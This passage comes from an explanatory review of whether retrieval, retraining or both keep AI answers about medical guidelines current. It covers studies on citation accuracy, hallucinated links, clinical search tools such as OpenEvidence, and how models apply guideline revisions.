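Warning readers that advice may be outdated helps, but giving them current advice would help more. Developers can try to do this by having the model retrieve new guidance or by retraining it on that guidance.

The best argument for retrieval is speed. When Cochrane replaced its 2014 review of probiotics for premature babies in 2023, a hospital whose model searched its own document collection could have swapped in the new version that day, without retraining the model. The next answer could have cited the new review and its year, and a doctor could have opened the review to check.

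The argument for retraining is strongest where search is missing or fails. Many people use models with search turned off, and a search can miss the right document. The model then answers from its weights, which only training changes. A model can also answer from its weights when it has been given retrieved text. In *Cited but Unused*, models attached citations to claims that came from their training, even though the cited passages gave different values. But a developer who relies on retraining has to retrain whenever guidance changes, which is four to six times a year for NCCN's lung-cancer guideline.

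### References from a document store

OpenScholar shows how much search can help with references. It scored below its base model on CiteVal, but that test gave it no documents. Asai, He and colleagues (2024, *OpenScholar*) designed it to work with 45 million open-access papers, which they split into 234 million passages of up to 250 words, adding the paper's title to each passage.

For each question, the system collects passages from the store, the paper database Semantic Scholar and a web search. A separate model ranks them by relevance. The language model then drafts an answer with citations to the best passages, writes up to three comments on the draft, searches again if something is missing, and revises. Finally, it looks for claims that need a reference and don't have one.

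A model that uses retrieval has little opportunity to invent a title, because each citation points to a passage that the search has found. Asai and colleagues report that OpenScholar's citations were about as accurate as those of human experts, while GPT-4o made up 78% to 90% of its citations when it answered without retrieved documents.

Most of this benefit seems to come from the search system, because a general model gained at least as much from it. Sixteen scientists compared the systems' answers with answers written by experts. They preferred the answers from OpenScholar's own 8-billion-parameter model 51% of the time, those from GPT-4o with the same search system 70% of the time, and those from GPT-4o without documents 32% of the time. The work later appeared in Nature (Ai2, *Now in Nature*, 2026).

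These results show whether references exist and support the text, but give little evidence of whether they are current. The store that Asai and colleagues used in their tests ended in January 2023, almost two years before they released the paper, so it would have lacked the 2023 probiotics review. The public version ran to October 2024. A live search might have found the review, but the system takes the ten most-cited papers from Semantic Scholar for each keyword and also considers citation counts in its final ranking. This is a sensible way to find established work, but a new review starts with no citations, while the version it replaces may have collected them for a decade. Favouring highly cited papers could therefore lead the system to superseded guidance.

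### Links from commercial models

Most people use commercial models that search the open web, and these can still give references that lead nowhere. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, checked the web links that ten such systems gave for 100 research questions. Eight were chat models with search, and two were deep research agents, which run many searches and write a long report.

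When a link didn't open, the researchers looked for it in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. An archived copy showed that the page had once existed. If there was no copy, they counted the link as hallucinated. Between 3.0% and 13.3% of each system's links were hallucinated, and between 5.4% and 18.5% failed to open in total, including links to pages that had once existed. The archive misses some real pages, so a few of the "hallucinated" links may have been genuine.

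More searching did not reliably produce better links. Google's research agent, based on Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave 113 links per question and had the highest hallucination rate, at 13.3%. OpenAI's agent gave 41 links per question, of which 3.5% were hallucinated. Rao and colleagues suggest that a model may combine the addresses of several pages it has read into one that looks plausible, much as a closed-book model combines references. OpenAI's agent may avoid this by citing only pages it has visited, but the researchers could not inspect either system to check.

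Three newer models were also asked questions from 32 academic and professional fields. In medicine, 17.4% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's links failed to open, compared with 4.0% in mathematics.

Their remedy is a short program called urlhealth, which a model can run on its own links before it answers. The program reports whether a link works, used to work or probably never existed, so the model can replace the bad ones. On 435 questions, the share of broken links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Elsewhere the paper gives slightly higher final rates, up to 1.8% for GPT-5.1, but the improvement is still large. The program could not classify 10% to 20% of links, usually because a site blocked it or required payment. When the researchers opened a sample of these in a real browser, 89% were live or merely blocked.

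However, the model has to act on the program's reports. In an early trial, the much smaller GPT-5-nano kept proposing links that the program had already flagged, in some cases through 14 rounds of correction.

This is an easy and effective fix for broken links, but it checks only that a page exists. A link to the 2014 probiotics review would pass as long as the page still opens.

### Clinical search tools

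Doctors increasingly use search tools built for medicine, of which OpenEvidence is the most studied. Its maker promises answers "grounded in the latest research, complete with references", in a press release quoted by Martyniuk and McNeil (2026) in *OpenEvidence*. Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, gave the tool 150 prompts and examined all 4,979 citations in its answers. They confirmed none as fabricated, and most were recent. *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a review of eleven evaluations, also found that the tool avoided fabricated citations, although its accuracy varied on complex cases.

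The share of recent references doesn't show how often the tool's advice is current. Lotan and colleagues did not test whether the references supported the tool's claims, and a recent reference can repeat an old recommendation. A guideline from 2015 may also still be in force.

In the largest comparison with general models, *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), 149 US physicians chose between paired answers from OpenEvidence and a general model. The 620 questions were ones that other doctors had put to OpenEvidence, and the general models were Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, all with web search. OpenEvidence's share of wins exceeded its share of losses by 38.8 percentage points for source quality and 24.7 points for accuracy.

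The result for source quality is weaker than it looks. In the main analysis, the physicians saw the text of each answer without its citations, so they could judge only the sources mentioned in the text. A smaller group did see the citations and gave similar ratings, but the median time per comparison was about two minutes, which is too short to look up many references. When two physicians rated the same pair of answers, their agreement on which was easier to verify was little better than chance.

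OpenEvidence also ran the survey, emailing 12,000 physicians, of whom 149 finished it, although Feng and colleagues are independent of the company and analysed the results without knowing which tool was which. They discuss another study in which general models did better than OpenEvidence. That study used 12 physicians at one institution and questions from an organisation's ChatGPT system. Spichak (2026) reported that OpenEvidence and UpToDate, a second clinical tool in the study, both objected to its methods. In each study the questions came from users of the kind of tool that won, which may explain part of the disagreement. Neither result shows which tool gives more current advice.

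Whether guidance is current also depends on where the patient is. In *Promise or Precaution*, eleven clinicians in six countries searched OpenEvidence for ten common conditions and told it where they worked. They judged that the results of searches from the United States matched management guidelines better than those from elsewhere. The study was small and exploratory, but a tool that retrieves the latest American guideline may still give a Kenyan doctor the wrong advice.

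### Finding the right version

Guan and colleagues reran TempoMed-Bench with two sets of search tools, ToolUniverse and Biomni, to test whether search keeps answers current. As before, each question named the year of either the current or the older guideline.

| System | Right about current guidance | Right about older guidance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 alone | 78.1% | 27.4% |
| GPT-4.1 with ToolUniverse | 76.9% | 30.9% |
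| GPT-4.1 with Biomni | 79.2% | 29.6% |
| GPT-5 alone | 79.7% | 37.7% |
| GPT-5 with ToolUniverse | 85.3% | 51.9% |
| GPT-5 with Biomni | 76.6% | 43.6% |

(The scores without search are higher than the 71% or so that both models got in the main test, apparently because these figures leave out invalid answers and "I don't know".)

The changes ranged from a loss of 3.15 points to a gain of 14.14, but the largest gain came on questions about the older guidance. On current guidance, the best result was a gain of 5.6 points, and two of the four combinations did slightly worse than the model alone. Differences of one or two points on 721 questions could be chance. Even so, search helped surprisingly little, given that the questions included the guideline's year and the tools could search the archive that held the guidelines.

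Guan and colleagues attribute the errors to conflicts between documents. In one failure they traced, the search found the correct guideline, but a general web search added other pages, and the model gave the wrong answer. They describe only one such case, so it is unclear how many of the errors have this cause. If it is common, a hospital could get better results by restricting the search to current guidelines than by adding search tools.

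### Applying the new guidance

A model can apply a revision incompletely even when it is given the right text. ChronoEvo measures this separately from search by including the updated evidence in each prompt. Zeng and colleagues scored every answer for recognition (whether it reflected the change) and full incorporation (whether it included every clinically important part of the change).

Suppose an old guideline offers a drug to all adults with a condition. The new one offers it only to adults over 65, at half the dose, with a kidney test after three months. A model that answers "the drug is now only for adults over 65" has recognised the revision but not fully incorporated it. A doctor who followed the answer might prescribe the old dose and skip the test.

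| Model | Recognised the revision | Clinically correct | Fully incorporated it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0% | 91.6% | 77.9% |
| MedGemma 27B | 94.1% | 82.6% | 60.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.8% | 80.2% | 58.5% |

Even GPT-5.6 Sol, the best of the 14 models, left something out or got something wrong in more than a fifth of its answers. Not every incomplete answer is dangerous. Two clinicians reviewed 300 of Qwen3-4B's answers and judged 144 incomplete. Of these, 61 were clinically incorrect and the other 83 were acceptable in what they covered.

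The results give little support to the idea that the model's memory of the old guidance gets in the way, which would be an argument for retraining. Qwen3-4B failed to incorporate the revision fully in 41.5% of its answers, but it kept outdated content in only 5.9%. More common faults included missing conditions, the wrong strength of recommendation and the wrong group of patients. Some of the outdated content may also have come from the prompt, which included the old recommendation.

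Zeng and colleagues then told Qwen3-4B to prioritise the updated evidence over conflicting older guidance. Outdated content fell from 5.9% to 4.3% of answers, and clinical correctness rose from 80.2% to 82.6%. Full incorporation of the updated evidence rose only from 58.5% to 59.3%, which could be due to chance. The instruction is worth including because it is easy to add, but it can't keep a model from overlooking the kidney test.

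GPT-5 both extracted the revisions and graded the answers, which could have biased the scores. The clinicians agreed with GPT-5 85% of the time on whether an answer fully incorporated a revision, and were somewhat stricter overall. A real system would probably do worse than these figures suggest, since it would first have to find the right guideline.

### What retraining changed

The most direct comparison of the two approaches favours retraining. In it, Huang and colleagues retrained Qwen3-4B with exercises based on NCCN's cancer guidelines, most successfully with matching questions. They also tried two forms of retrieval and two forms of knowledge editing, which aims to change a model's behaviour on chosen facts without affecting anything else.

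They tested each version on SEER-Bench, their set of cancer-staging cases, and on HealthBench Professional, which uses real conversations between clinicians and a chatbot to measure more general clinical ability.

| Version of Qwen3-4B | Correct stage | Correct stage and reasoning | General clinical score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 57.6% | 50.7% | 0.247 |
| Trained on matching questions | 64.8% | 59.6% | 0.263 |
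| Basic retrieval | 59.6% | 47.2% | 0.177 |
| Retrieval with CARE | 60.0% | 52.0% | 0.195 |
| Editing with RECIPE | 63.8% | 49.2% | 0.099 |
| Editing with AlphaEdit | 57.9% | 48.0% | 0.087 |

Training on matching questions raised the staging score by 7.2 points, compared with 2.0 for basic retrieval, without harming the general clinical score. The other three exercise formats also beat retrieval on staging, scoring between 61.5% and 62.7%. Editing with RECIPE came close to the best staging result, at 63.8%, but cut the general clinical score from 0.247 to 0.099, a loss that a hospital could hardly accept in exchange. RECIPE also left the model slightly worse at giving the correct stage for the correct reasons, so the model seems to have learned some of the answers without the rules behind them.

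Practice may explain part of retraining's lead. The training exercises had the model work through patient cases, and SEER-Bench also presents patient cases. A retrieved guideline states the rule but gives the model no practice in applying it. If the training mainly taught current rules, accuracy should have risen most where the rules had changed most. Huang and colleagues found only a slight difference, with accuracy rising by 7.9 points on cases whose staging rules had changed in at least three successive revisions and by 6.3 points on cases with fewer changes. Much of the improvement may therefore be in staging generally.

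The drop in the general score with retrieval also needs careful interpretation. If the search added cancer guidelines to questions about other subjects, the extra text could have distracted a small model. A hospital could avoid this by adding no text when the search finds nothing relevant, but it could not so easily undo damage to the weights from retraining.

Huang and colleagues work for Xunfei Healthcare, part of the Chinese AI company iFlytek. They have released the test and their code, so outsiders can check whether a stronger retrieval system would close the gap. Training is not the only way to reach these scores, since Claude Opus 4.6, a much larger general model, got 67.3% on SEER-Bench with no special training or search. For somebody who doesn't need a small model, switching to a newer general one may be easier than updating an old one.

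Before these experiments, FineTuneBench (2024) tested whether commercial fine-tuning services could teach models new and updated knowledge. Zeng and colleagues note that this knowledge included medical guidelines. They distinguish learning a revision through fine-tuning from applying it fully, which a retrained model must also do.

### Using both

Developers can also both retrain a model and give it documents. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested this combination in *Assessing and Mitigating Medical Knowledge Drift and Conflicts in Large Language Models*, using DriftMedQA, a benchmark built on 195 current recommendations about HIV and diabetes. They wrote a false "outdated" version of each recommendation, for example by changing an age limit from 60 to 70, and used a language model to turn both versions into patient scenarios, 4,290 in total. The model being tested had to endorse the current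 advice and reject the outdated advice.

Agreeing was much easier than rejecting. GPT-4o endorsed 90% of the current recommendations but rejected only 39.5% of the outdated ones. Models also often endorsed both versions of the same recommendation, which cannot both be right. Wu and colleagues measured this as

conflict rate = pairs with both versions endorsed / pairs with at least one version endorsed

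Retrieval gave the model the two stored recommendations that best matched the scenario. Preference training taught the model to favour endorsing the current version of each recommendation over endorsing the outdated one. Combining the two methods gave the best overall accuracy and the lowest conflict rate in all three small models tested.

Retrieval alone made two of the three models less consistent. Llama 3 8B's conflict rate was 45% at baseline, 70% with retrieval, 43% with preference training, and 26% with both. For Ministral 8B, retrieval alone raised the rate from 34% to 40%, while the combination cut it to 10%. Wu and colleagues suggest that when a retrieved recommendation closely resembles the outdated advice in the scenario, a small model may treat the resemblance as support and miss the changed detail. Preference training on pairs of near-identical recommendations would train it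 to detect that detail.

This is a plausible reason to combine the methods, but the test conditions favoured both. The store held only the 195 correct recommendations, and training continued until the model could tell each one from its false counterpart. The new scenarios used these same recommendations.

The outdated advice was also artificial and may never have appeared in a guideline, so a model had no particular reason to have learned it. Real superseded guidance may appear in thousands of articles, which could make it harder to reject. DriftMedQA therefore shows that training can help a model use a retrieved recommendation, but not that training and retrieval together can overcome old advice the model has learned.

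### Scoring version, date and reference together

These studies each measure part of what a doctor needs. Lotan and colleagues checked that references exist, Guan and colleagues checked which version a model chose, and Zeng and colleagues checked whether it applied the new text in full. Scores from separate tests don't show how often an answer is right on every count. Suppose a system gives the current recommendation in 80% of its answers, the right date in 80% and a sound reference in 80%. The share of answers right on all three counts could be anything from 40% to 80%, depending on how much the errors overlap.

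A single test could measure that share directly. Researchers would take several hundred real guideline revisions and ask open questions about them without naming a year. An answer would pass only if:

- it fully applied the recommendation now in force
- it gave the correct year for that recommendation
- it cited a real document that supports the recommendation and that nobody has replaced

The researchers would compare four systems made from one model: the original, a copy retrained on the new guidelines, and each of these two with search added. The document store would contain both the old and new guidelines, as the web does. For some questions, they would remove the new guideline from the store to see what each system does when the search fails. Six months later, they would repeat the test with fresh revisions, adding the new documents to the store without changing the models' weights,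 to see how quickly the benefit of retraining wears off.

The results would also let a developer work out whether retraining is worth its cost. If retraining helps only when the search misses the current guideline, then

gain from retraining = share of questions the search misses × improvement on those questions

In Wu and colleagues' experiment, the search found the right recommendation for 92% of scenarios. Retraining that raised accuracy by 30 points on the other 8% would add only 2.4 points overall. A search across millions of documents, many of them superseded, would probably miss more often. If it missed 40% of the time, the same 30-point gain on the missed scenarios would add 12 points overall.
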